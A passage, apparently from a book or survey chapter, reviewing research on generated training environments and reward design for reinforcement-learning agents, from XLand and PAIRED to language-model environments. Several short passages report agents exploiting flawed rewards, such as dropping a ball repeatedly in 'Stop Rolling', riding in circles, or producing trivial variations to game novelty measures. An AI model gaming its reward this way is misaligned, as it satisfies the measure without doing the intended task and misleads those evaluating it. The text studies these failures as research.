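Fruit Market's designers found a helpful reward by experimenting, but training can also adjust the reward automatically. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team that captures more flags in five minutes wins. Agents saw only the pixels on their screens and their game points, and a program generated a new map for every game.

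Winning was the real objective, but the reward for it was so sparse that an agent trained on that reward alone learned nothing. Hide-and-seek's reward is just as simple, but agents receive it on every step after the preparation phase, and the wrestlers had an exploration reward to help them begin learning. A simple reward can therefore be enough for complex behavior if it is not too sparse.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together and gave each its own weights for 13 events that earn points, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Training had two levels:

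- Within its own games, each agent learned by reinforcement learning to maximize its weighted points.
- Across the population, the program replaced agents that won too rarely with altered copies of better ones, including their reward weights.

This arrangement has the same structure as the evolutionary account of animal drives. Winning corresponds to producing offspring, and the weighted points correspond to hunger and pain.

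The resulting agents beat strong human players on maps that neither had seen before. A team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. Agents with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving before they reached the level of strong humans. The evolved rewards may not explain the whole difference, because the agents with hand-tuned rewards also trained against copies of themselves instead of a varied population.

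The evolved weights changed during training. At first, agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag both doubled. Agents spent more time defending their home base as that penalty grew. This defensive behavior is less surprising than it looks, because the reward had come to favor it, although no person had chosen the weights. People still chose the events, since all 13 came from the game's scoring system.

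Some agents also learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, as human players often do. Jaderberg and colleagues saw this tactic only in agents whose networks processed the game on both a fast and a slow time scale.

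## Experiments in generated task spaces: XLand and the Adaptive Agent

Hide-and-seek and capture the flag each have one set of rules, so agents eventually run out of new problems to set each other. A program that generates new rules as well as new maps could delay this. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, XLand, built at DeepMind. The researchers trained agents on a changing selection of XLand's games and tested them on games held out of training.

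### How XLand builds a task

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of the other players.

To make a world, the program lays tiles on a rectangular grid to form floors at different heights, with ramps between them. Rules about neighboring tiles ensure the floors join into connected areas. A 9 by 9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The program then places movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, each black, purple or yellow, and up to three players. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.

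Each player in a game has a goal made up of relations that are true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". The program has about 200 relations, including negations. It joins relations with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or" to make a goal. With three options of three relations each, it can produce more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games.

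On each step, a player's reward is 1 if its goal holds and 0 if it doesn't. If a true relation counts as 1 and a false one as 0, then

r = max over the options of (min over the relations in that option).

The minimum is 1 only if every relation in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied.

For example, a goal might require the agent either to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding the yellow sphere. The table shows an invented episode of 900 steps, XLand's standard length, which takes two minutes in real time.

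| Steps | What happens | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | The agent looks for the spheres | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 201–500 | The agent holds the purple sphere beside the yellow one, with no opponent in sight | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 501–600 | The opponent appears and removes the purple sphere with its gadget | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 601–900 | The opponent carries off the yellow sphere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

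Without discounting, the return is 400, the number of steps on which the goal held. The agent gets no reward for approaching a sphere. It never observes its reward, so it has to judge from the image it sees whether its goal holds. It also never observes its opponent's goal.

The behavior a goal calls for depends on the rest of the task. Suppose two players want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open room, each should go to the nearest one. If walls hide the spheres, a player may have to remember the way. If the only visible sphere is on a floor the player can't reach, the player may have to use another object to climb up. An opponent that removes other players on sight also makes hiding useful.

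Viewed as a contextual MDP, XLand can change the reward from task to task, as well as the world and the other players. The reward always has the same form, which is a test of whether a generated goal is true.

### Selecting tasks the agent can learn from

Many randomly generated tasks are useless for training a particular agent, because it either never gets any reward or already does well. Stooke and colleagues therefore filtered the tasks. For each proposed task, the program ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. It accepted the task only if it passed three tests:

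- The agent rarely gets a high return.
- The agent usually beats the random policy by a set margin.
- The random policy gets a low return.

With the example thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give, the program would accept a task only if the random policy averaged below 5, the agent never scored above 450, and the agent beat the random policy by at least 2 in every one of the ten episodes. A task would pass if the agent scored between 20 and 200 while the random policy scored nothing, but it would fail if both scored nothing.

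Filtering and reward shaping both address the problem that an agent early in training may never find a sparse reward. Filtering leaves out tasks from which the agent would learn nothing, rather than adding reward terms, and can bring those tasks back once the agent has improved.

The best thresholds change during training, so Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. From time to time, the program compared two agents on a separate set of tasks. If one did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, a copy of it with slightly altered settings replaced the other. Jaderberg and colleagues had used the same method to evolve reward weights in capture the flag, whereas in XLand it evolved the rule for selecting tasks. As the agents improved, the selected tasks had stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with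 fewer options, although nobody had programmed a preference for any of these.

Training ran for five generations. At the start of each later generation, the agents learned partly by matching the action probabilities of the previous generation's best agent, a method called distillation. That agent also joined the pool of opponents and partners. When Stooke and colleagues trained the fourth generation for as long as the fifth, it did worse than the fifth, so the gain did not come just from longer training.

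For the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues also changed the reward. In self reward-play, as they called it, the agent earned

|r(now) − r(one step earlier)|,

which is 1 whenever the goal becomes true or stops being true. After putting a cube on a floor, the agent could earn more only by taking it off again. Under the ordinary reward, an agent has some reason to leave objects alone, because it can't see its reward and might lose it by moving something. Self reward-play removes that reason and encourages the agent to learn how to change its surroundings.

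### Scores on held-out tasks

Some XLand tasks allow far higher returns than others, so an average return would be a poor measure of general ability. Stooke and colleagues instead divided an agent's return for each goal by the return of the best mixture of agents they had trained, then reported percentiles of these normalized scores. A 10th percentile of 82 percent means that the agent scored at least 82 percent on about nine-tenths of the goals. Scores can exceed 100 percent because the earlier agents used for comparison did not play perfectly.

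The test set contained 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each with seven different sets of co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks.

| | Best agent of generation 2 | Best agent of generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalized score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalized score | 79% | 112% |

Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which the final agent never earned a reward and found that a person could not have solved them either. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

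They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek, and kept them out of training. The final agent's average return on these was 585 out of a possible 900. In one task, "Stop Rolling", the agent earns a reward while a ball is neither in its hands nor touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the ball and dropped it, earning a little reward each time it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and often trapped it against a wall with its body. Both policies meet the reward condition, but only the second does what the task's name suggests.

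Further training on single tasks improved the agent quickly. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, its return rose from 39 to 77 percent of the maximum after 100 million more steps, which took about 30 minutes. An agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9 percent.

### Improvised ramps and other emergent behavior

In one hand-written task, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. The generator never produced such a world in training. The agent walked around looking for a way up, then threw objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab with its gadget and walked up it to the pyramid.

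This is simple tool use, but the agent may not have planned it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent might have been looking for a hidden ramp, or might have learned to disturb its surroundings when nothing else worked. It failed at tasks that required several ramps in a row. In a task where it should have built a bridge first, it walked into a chasm with no way out. Training worlds had no inescapable places, so the agent had never been penalized for falling into one. The generator's guarantee that players could move around the world therefore affected what the agent learned, even though it was not part of the reward.

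Other behavior was more systematic. In a room with three cubes, the agent had to put the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other. It rearranged the cubes for about 50 seconds, looking at the result each time, and stopped when it reached an arrangement that satisfied the goal. The reward included no term for experimenting. The agent also could not observe its reward, so it must have learned to recognize success by sight.

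Stooke and colleagues also made 13 successive versions of the fifth-generation agent play hide-and-seek against each other. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although they had never trained against each other and hide-and-seek was not among the training games. They appear to have improved through skills learned in other games, though some of those games did include goals such as seeing another player. Baker and colleagues' agents, by contrast, trained only on hide-and-seek.

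### Ablations of the training process

Stooke and colleagues tested the early stage of training by removing parts of it. With the full method, an agent earned some reward on 84 percent of the test tasks after 16 billion steps. That share dropped significantly when they removed task filtering or self reward-play, and with none of these aids the agent learned nothing useful. To start learning, the agent therefore needed a suitable selection of tasks and, for a time, a different reward, in addition to a vast supply of tasks with a simple true-or-false test.

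A later-stage ablation compared agents by the 10th percentile of their normalized scores. Replacing the evolving population with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's result by about 20 percent. Also replacing the network with a simpler one lowered it by about another 30 percent. Removing only task filtering lowered it by about 65 percent. Filtering had the largest effect, but the parts may interact, so these percentages are not each part's share of the agent's performance.

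The network also contributed to the agent's behavior, because its design reflected the form of XLand's goals. It estimated the future reward from each option in a goal separately and could switch its attention to the most promising one. A second training signal taught it to predict which relations in its goal were true. The designers therefore put knowledge about the reward into the network while keeping the reward itself simple.

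### The Adaptive Agent and its hidden rules

XLand's agents knew their goals, and objects always behaved in the same way. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced XLand 2.0, which adds production rules that differ between tasks. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. The program can hide all or part of the rules from the agent. An agent that needs a purple cube then has to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination may destroy something it needs.

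Bauer and colleagues trained their Adaptive Agent, AdA, by meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly. In each episode, AdA attempted a single task one to six times. Each attempt, or trial, lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and the world then reset to its starting state. AdA kept its memory from one trial to the next and, unlike the 2021 agents, observed its rewards. Training favored networks that used observations from early trials to do better in later ones. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so any improvement between trials had to come from memory.

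Bauer and colleagues generated a pool of tasks in advance and tried two ways of selecting training tasks from it. One was a filter like the 2021 version, except that the comparison policy did nothing instead of acting at random. The other, prioritized level replay, kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, meaning the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. A new task entered the archive only if its estimated regret was higher than the lowest there.

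AdA's main single-player version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. Bauer and colleagues tested it on 1,000 generated tasks that were not in its training set, and it did better with more trials on over 80 percent of them. On a task called "Wrong Pair Disappears", it tried different combinations of objects in the first trials, sometimes reaching a dead end. After finding the right combination, it repeated the solution more efficiently. The reward still depended only on whether the goal was met, so experimenting and then refining a solution is emergent behavior in the strict sense. The structure of the episodes made experimenting worthwhile, because information from a failed trial could raise the reward in later ones.

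Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved their median scores over the trials, and AdA's rose at least as steeply in most cases. Comparing absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training tasks. AdA solved some tasks that people could not, probably because they required difficult control.

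In a separate experiment, a version of the agent trained on two-player cooperative tasks learned to divide the work with a copy of itself. The players shared a goal, but their reward did not specify who should do what.

### Scaling the agent and the task pool

Bauer and colleagues varied the agent and its tasks in separate experiments with different settings, so effects in different rows of this table are not directly comparable.

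| What varied | Versions compared | Result on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, the same with attention, transformer | Without attention, the agent failed to adapt; the transformer did best |
| Task selection | Uniform, filtered, prioritized replay | Both selective methods did much better than uniform sampling; replay did best |
| Size of the transformer | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Larger networks did better, especially with more trials |
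| Length of memory | About 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory helped, especially with more trials |
| Size of the task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave better scores |

Attention lets a network look up particular past moments instead of compressing everything into one running summary. Bauer and colleagues ran each ablation with a single random seed because they had seen little variation between seeds.

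Scaling up the network also depended on distillation. When trained from scratch, a transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. The larger network outperformed the smaller one when it spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly from a trained 23-million-parameter teacher. Distillation helped even when the teacher and student were the same size and the total amount of experience was equal. How much an agent learns from a rich environment can therefore depend heavily on how its training begins.

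The experiment on task pool size is the most direct evidence about variety. Bauer and colleagues trained networks of two sizes on a smaller and a larger pool of tasks. The larger pool improved scores for both networks, but it helped the larger network more, perhaps because larger networks overfit more to a small pool.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of complete tasks was not the limiting factor. If trial lengths and the number of trials are spread evenly over their ranges, an episode lasts about 650 steps. A run of 100 billion steps then has about 150 million episodes, fewer than the number of tasks in the smaller pool. But that pool combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, so an agent would encounter each world tens of thousands of times. The larger pool had 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, and its advantage probably came from repeating each world and game less often.

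The two pools differ in both worlds and games, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied terrain from that of more varied rules and goals. Each goal also defines its own reward, so the larger pool had many more rewards, although all had the same form. Neither Stooke and colleagues nor Bauer and colleagues tested the same tasks with a dense reward, such as one for approaching the right object. Their ablations measure the effects of task selection, variety and scale under one kind of reward. The only real change of reward, self reward-play, had a large effect. AdA worked without it, but it also had a different algorithm, network and curriculum, so the reason is unclear.

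Task complexity had a separate effect. Bauer and colleagues compared two task distributions of equal size and found that making the network larger helped less on the simpler one. They tested agents on the same kind of task they had trained on, so some of the difference may arise because simple tasks leave less room for improvement.

### An open version of XLand

DeepMind did not release XLand, and training AdA took five weeks. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore built *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open two-dimensional grid version that can run millions of steps per second. Its tasks have the same structure as XLand's. In one, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, which the agent has to put near a green circle. If the agent instead puts the purple square next to a yellow circle, the task becomes impossible for the rest of that trial. The rules and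 the goal are hidden from the agent. The largest ready-made sets contain three million tasks, with up to 18 rules per task.

Nikulin and colleagues trained a much simpler agent than AdA, with a recurrent network and no attention. On the most varied set of one million tasks, its performance was still well below optimal after a trillion steps, ten times as many as in AdA's main run. When they left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those goals, even in the simplest set of tasks. Varied tasks and long training were not enough for this agent, which agrees with AdA's ablation, where the recurrent network without attention also failed to adapt. However, the two environments and training methods differ too much for this to count as a replication.

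The same general approach has since spread to other kinds of agent. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) varies the number and diversity of training tasks for robots that pick up household objects, then tests the robots on unseen tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, keeps only synthetic tasks that some model has solved, and gives a reward only for passing a final check.

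### Agents trained inside generated video

XLand can generate only combinations of the tiles, objects and relations its designers wrote. A world model, which is a neural network trained to predict what will happen next, has no such fixed list, and some can generate a playable video of a place from a text description. In *SIMA 2*, DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used one of these, Genie 3, to train an agent that sees only a screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

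The agent, SIMA 2, had extensive training before it practiced in new environments without further human demonstrations. It began as Gemini, Google's language and vision model, and learned to act mainly from recordings of people playing video games. Without the game training, Gemini succeeded in only 3 to 7 percent of tasks in the training games.

Generated video has no list of object positions to check a goal against, so a separate Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring model's instructions to match human preferences. Another Gemini model could propose the tasks.

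The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds of practice it scored above 50 on all of them. In a second experiment with generated tasks, the trained agent followed a person's instructions and got far enough in the game to build a shelter within an hour, which the original agent could not do.

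The SIMA Team used Genie 3 to train the agent in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and to test it in natural scenes, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. This is early evidence that practice in generated worlds carries over to different ones. But the scores came from the same kind of model that supplied the training reward, so part of the rise could reflect behavior that the model scores highly rather than better navigation. The shelter in ASKA is stronger evidence because it didn't depend on a score. The SIMA Team did not compare training on few and many generated worlds, so the benefit of variety is unmeasured.

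Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4*, a version of the Genie world model with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned world model, where it can start them from new images and give them new instructions, such as moving a pot from a drying rack to the counter.

*RoboScape-R* (2025) uses one world model for both the environment and the reward. Given an instruction and a starting image, the model generates an image of the finished task, which helps determine the reward. Replacing the model would change both the environment and the reward, so separating their effects would require combining the environment from one model with the reward from another.

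## Whether generated environments remove specification work or move it

XLand's reward is very simple, but people wrote the list of relations that a goal can contain, the rules for laying tiles and the tests that filter tasks. This suggests that designers who simplify the reward move their specification work into the environment generator, where they choose the objects it can place, the ranges of its parameters, its difficulty filter and its test for success. If so, a reward's length is a poor measure of how much the designer has specified. The total work may still fall, because one generator can produce a great many tasks.

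### Two generated tasks, decision by decision

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes POET, a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated walker. POET starts with an easy course and a walker trained on it, then copies the course with small changes. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers, and transfers the best of those walkers to it. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes each task as a program. One example is a bridge with moving segments.

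| Decision | Obstacle course in POET | Bridge task in OMNI-EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator and robot | People | People |
| Kinds of object | People: hills, gaps, tree stumps | Language model |
| Sizes and positions | Program, by small changes | Language model |
| Reward | People: cross quickly | Language model: progress across the bridge |
| What is too easy or too hard | People: score thresholds | Language model, from a record of past successes and failures |
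| Starting point | People: one easy course | People: a few sample tasks and the prompts |

The thesis fits POET well. Its reward has no term for jumping, but its designers chose to put gaps in the ground, and a walker needs something like a jump to cross one. Clune points out that this generator could never produce a door, a tire swing or a game of chess.

People decided much less about the bridge, but they still chose the simulator, the sample tasks, the wording of the prompts and a robot with six possible actions. Human intentions also entered the generator through its training data, because the language model learned from human writing which tasks count as worthwhile.

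### Environment shaping

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* that much of the manual work in robotics already goes into the environment. They define environment shaping as changing an environment, including its reward, so that an agent can learn in it. They distinguish shaping from modeling, which is building a simulated copy of the situation. To train a robot to unload a dishwasher, a designer first models the machine and a few loads of dishes. Shaping then includes choosing how to vary the loads, what the robot observes, what its actions mean and when an attempt ends.

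Park and colleagues tested how much shaping matters on three tasks from IsaacGymEnvs, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They replaced one component of the environment at a time with an unshaped version, such as raw torques for actions or the full simulator state for observations, and retrained the policy. They scored every policy in a fully unshaped environment.

| Component made plain | Humanoid | Robot hand | Four-legged ANYmal |
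|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,554 | 38,777 | −45 |
| Reward | 5,237 | 0 | −2,789 |
| Actions | 67 | 21,530 | −2,499 |
| Observations | 0 | 2,114 | −2,656 |
| Early endings | 705 | 0 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 5,735 | 0 | −17 |
| Varied goals | – | 141,155 | −2,516 |

The humanoid kept 69 percent of its score with a sparse reward but lost all of it with raw observations. A designer could therefore use a very simple reward and still have most of the work to do. The results also differ between robots, since training with a single goal more than tripled the hand's score but ruined ANYmal's. Park and colleagues write that ending episodes early helped in all three tasks, but their figures show no benefit for ANYmal.

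The components also interact. Park and colleagues simulated a designer who improves one component at a time, choosing between the plain version and the human-made one. In every task, this procedure could get stuck at several different designs, which differed in two to four components.

Automated design ran into the same difficulty. Eureka, a method in which GPT-4 writes candidate code and revises the best of it, matched human designers on ANYmal when it designed only one component. It scored 0.986 for the reward, 0.967 for the observations and 0.982 for the actions, against 0.973 for the human design. When it designed the reward and observations together, it scored 0.196, and when it had to design all three, GPT-4 wrote no working code. Newer language models can write entire environments, so this result is better evidence that the components depend on each other than that language models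 can't design them.

### How many environments would do

How much work the designer has to do depends on how many environments lead to the wanted behavior. AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) described two hypotheses about this for general intelligence in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments would lead a learner to general intelligence. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare, and a designer has to find the particular features that matter.

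Ngo argued that the hard-paths hypothesis should be taken seriously. Training on chess and Go produced programs that could only play those games, although researchers had expected the games to require general intelligence. Human evolution is weak evidence for easy paths, because any beings able to ask how intelligence arises must have evolved in an environment good enough to produce it. Ngo also imagined giving other species as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or energy use. Ngo expected that most of them would still not reach advanced mathematics after a hundred million years, perhaps because they live alone or can't handle complex tools.

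A commenter objected that a poor simulator had never kept anyone from solving Go. Ngo replied that the question was whether better environments would bring much faster progress, and that existing tasks didn't bear on it. But Ngo agreed that GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, was a reason to think the environment mattered less than the post had suggested.

Developers have since invested heavily in environments. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that most of the computing used to train language models now goes into reinforcement-learning environments. Text gave these models a broad start without anyone designing an environment, but developers evidently don't consider it sufficient.

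Clune proposed an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the network's architecture, the learning rule and the training environments instead of having people design them, because learned components have often replaced hand-designed ones, as they did in computer vision. Clune is betting that general principles for making good environments are easier to state than a full curriculum.

An environment generator needs its own objective, and Clune calls the choice of that objective a wide-open question. Rewarding environments for the intelligence they produce would give no guidance early on, just as an IQ test would be useless for breeding smarter bacteria. Clune suggested rewarding an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than agents starting from scratch and still have something to learn. Researchers would then have to design a reward for the generator instead of the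 agent.

### Regret as the generator's reward

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) rewarded the environment generator for regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Regret also guided the selection of AdA's training tasks.

The paper's example has two policies, one that stays put and one that searches. Its two environments can be pictured as a maze with a reachable goal and a maze whose goal is walled off.

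| Policy | Return, reachable goal | Return, walled-off goal | Regret, reachable goal | Regret, walled-off goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Search | 100 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Staying put has the better worst-case return (0, against −1 for searching), but searching has far lower worst-case regret (1, against 100 for staying put). A generator rewarded for lowering the agent's return would wall off the goal, and the agent would learn nothing useful. A generator rewarded for the agent's regret would gain almost nothing by walling off the goal.

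Nobody knows the highest possible return in a newly generated maze, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent in the same mazes. PAIRED estimates regret as the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average. If neither agent can reach the goal, the estimate is zero.

The reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken)/(step limit). If the limit is 250 steps and the first agent fails, the estimated regret is 0.82 when the second agent needs 50 steps and 0.28 when it needs 200. The generator therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the first agent can't solve, and it has to make harder mazes as that agent improves.

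Agents trained this way solved a hand-drawn labyrinth in 40 percent of attempts and a hand-drawn maze in 18 percent. Agents trained on random layouts never solved either. Agents trained with a generator optimized to minimize their return solved the labyrinth in 10 percent of attempts and never solved the maze.

People still chose the grid of 169 cells, the limit of 50 walls, the agent's field of view, the goal and the step limit. They also chose how the generator draws a maze. In the version that worked, the generator picks a cell for the agent, then one for the goal, then one for each wall. In another version, it went through the cells in order and chose what to put in each. The mazes the agents solved had an average path length of about 15 steps with the first version and about 2 with the second. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of the second kind makes mostly impossible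 mazes, which give it no regret to learn from. The generator had a sparse-reward problem too, and its designers solved it through their choice of action space.

### Searching over settings and judging tasks

A simpler way to automate design is to search over the environment's settings, as one would search over the settings of a learning algorithm. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* does this for controlling electricity grids. An outer program picks the settings, an agent trains in the resulting environment, and the program uses the agent's scores to choose the next settings. The search covers 15 settings, including how much training data comes from realistic records and how much is random. On five problems, the search consistently found better designs than a manual baseline.

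People still had to list the 15 settings and decide how to score the agent, here by how often it broke the grid's limits and how far its costs were from optimal. The learning algorithm stayed fixed, so the search may find an environment that suits only that algorithm.

Filtering a large space of tasks by difficulty still leaves many dull ones, such as rearranging silverware in slightly different ways. Simple formulas for novelty have a similar problem, because agents tend to exploit them by producing trivial variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting and divided the sampling weight of the others by 1,000. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on randomly sampled tasks or on tasks selected only for learning progress.

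Zhang and colleagues decided beforehand which tasks were interesting. They mixed 15 such tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a larger number of logs, and 1,023 that were far too hard. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the language model's judgments of which tasks are boring matched the researchers' own, but weaker evidence that those judgments are right, since the researchers also chose the tasks used to test them.

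### SPADE, a designer that learns

In OMNI-EPIC, the language model that writes the tasks doesn't learn from the results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, trained the designer as well. One language model alternates between two roles. As designer, it writes an environment as a Python program, with its own rules, reward and ending, and adds a hint that must not give away the answer. As agent, it attempts the task with and without the hint. The regret estimate is

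average return with the hint − average return without it.

In a task about sound, for example, the average return rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint, so the regret was 0.35. If a task is too easy or impossible, the hint makes little difference.

Regret makes up only 40 percent of the designer's reward in practice. The other 60 percent depends on how often the agent wins without the hint, and is highest when the win rate is between 40 and 60 percent. People chose both this range and the weights, so the designer's reward is hand-shaped even though nobody writes rewards for individual tasks.

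Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on games designed this way and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. Its average score rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 53.0 after training on a set of 400 hand-engineered environments. Other versions of SPADE show how much the remaining choices mattered:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
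| Full method | 58.3 |
| Two skill categories instead of six | 53.7 |
| No human documents as source material | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Designer neither trained nor given a memory | 40.5 |

People wrote the list of six categories, which includes spatial reasoning and causal inference. With only two of the six categories, the gain over the untrained model fell from 8.1 points to 3.5. A few words from a person therefore had about as much effect as 15,000 documents of source material. People also wrote the prompts and validity checks and chose the learning algorithm.

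Training the designer added something nobody had specified. The share of its physics tasks with the governing formula in the opening message fell from 25 to 5 percent, although the instructions to the designer never changed.

### What designers gain from generators

These examples support the relocation thesis about where designers' intentions go, but they don't show that designers save no effort. In SPADE's main run, the designer could write a new set of 24 games every four rounds for 400 rounds, or up to 2,400 games, from one set of prompts and checks. Writing 2,400 rewards by hand would take a person much more work. Dennis and colleagues also reused PAIRED's rule for a one-legged hopper, where the generator chose forces on the joints instead of walls but the definition of regret stayed the same.

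A situation can also be easier to describe than the behavior it calls for. A designer can specify a range of gap widths with two numbers, while a reward for jumping would have to define a jump separately for a walker and a four-legged robot. Describing the situation also lets the agent find its own solution. XLand's designers did not have to think of using a slab as a ramp, and a reward for climbing existing ramps would have discouraged it. The advantage shrinks when the designer cares how the agent solves a problem, because the generator then has to produce situations in which the unwanted methods fail.

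Measuring how much work generated environments save would require counting designers' hours, including those spent on failed attempts. Park and colleagues have called for benchmarks that include these hours and start from unshaped tasks, because current benchmarks don't show the work that went into preparing them.

### Errors in rewards and errors in generators

An error in a reward function rewards the agent for the wrong behavior, so training tends to produce that behavior. Anyone watching Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles could see the problem, but someone looking only at its high return would have missed it.

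Generators can fail by producing bad tasks or by leaving out situations that matter. Bad tasks are often easy to find, because people can inspect and measure samples before training finishes. For example, SPADE's designer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row when given no source documents, and counting distinct tasks would reveal the repetition.

Errors in choosing among tasks are less obvious but still measurable. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common estimates of regret that don't need a second agent. On 2,500 generated levels of a robot-navigation task, neither estimate reliably identified the levels the agent solved only sometimes. One rose slightly with the agent's success rate, and the other was high for many levels the agent had already mastered. Agents therefore spent much of their training on levels from which they could learn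 little. Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. This is 0.25 for a level it solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always solves. Their method outperformed existing methods in four test environments. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses one of the older estimates.

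Generators that write their own rewards can also make reward errors, and a person cannot watch thousands of tasks. SPADE checks that each program runs and, for tasks that involve software tools, that the agent can meet every success criterion, but a program can pass both checks and still reward the wrong thing.

Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. An agent gains nothing from a situation that never occurs, so training doesn't reveal the omission. Scores from XLand's training worlds, for example, could not have revealed that an agent would walk into a chasm. Rutherford and colleagues recommend testing an agent on 10,000 randomly generated solvable levels and reporting its results on the worst of them. They consider hand-designed test levels arbitrary, and their test is a better measure of reliability within the generator's range. But its levels also come from the generator, so finding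 what the generator leaves out requires tests from another source, such as Dennis and colleagues' hand-drawn mazes.

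## Language-model agents: comparisons of environment variety and reward design

A language model can train in hundreds of environments during one run, whereas most simulated walkers train in one or a few. Researchers can therefore add environments to the training set and measure the effect of each one. They have less often kept the tasks the same and changed the reward.

### Environments that contain their own reward

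For a language model, an environment is usually a set of tasks, any tools the model may use, and a checker that decides whether the model succeeded. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) define it in *RLVE* as a question template, a program that generates problems, and a verifier that computes the reward. In their sorting environment, the program picks random numbers, the template turns them into a sorting question, and the verifier compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, the program can create an integration problem by choosing a function and differentiating it, and the model then has to recover the original function.

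Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, used GPT-5 to write environments that imitate everyday software, such as an online shop. Each has a database, about 35 tools for reading and changing it, ten tasks, and code that compares the database before and after an agent attempts a task. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, they generated 1,000 environments for about $57 per 100 environments.

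*RLVE* and a survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), both count the checker as part of the environment. The checker also determines the reward, often through a simple pass-or-fail test. Adding an environment therefore usually adds a new reward rule, as with XLand's generated goals, so the number of environments measures the variety of both tasks and rewards.

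### One programming environment or four

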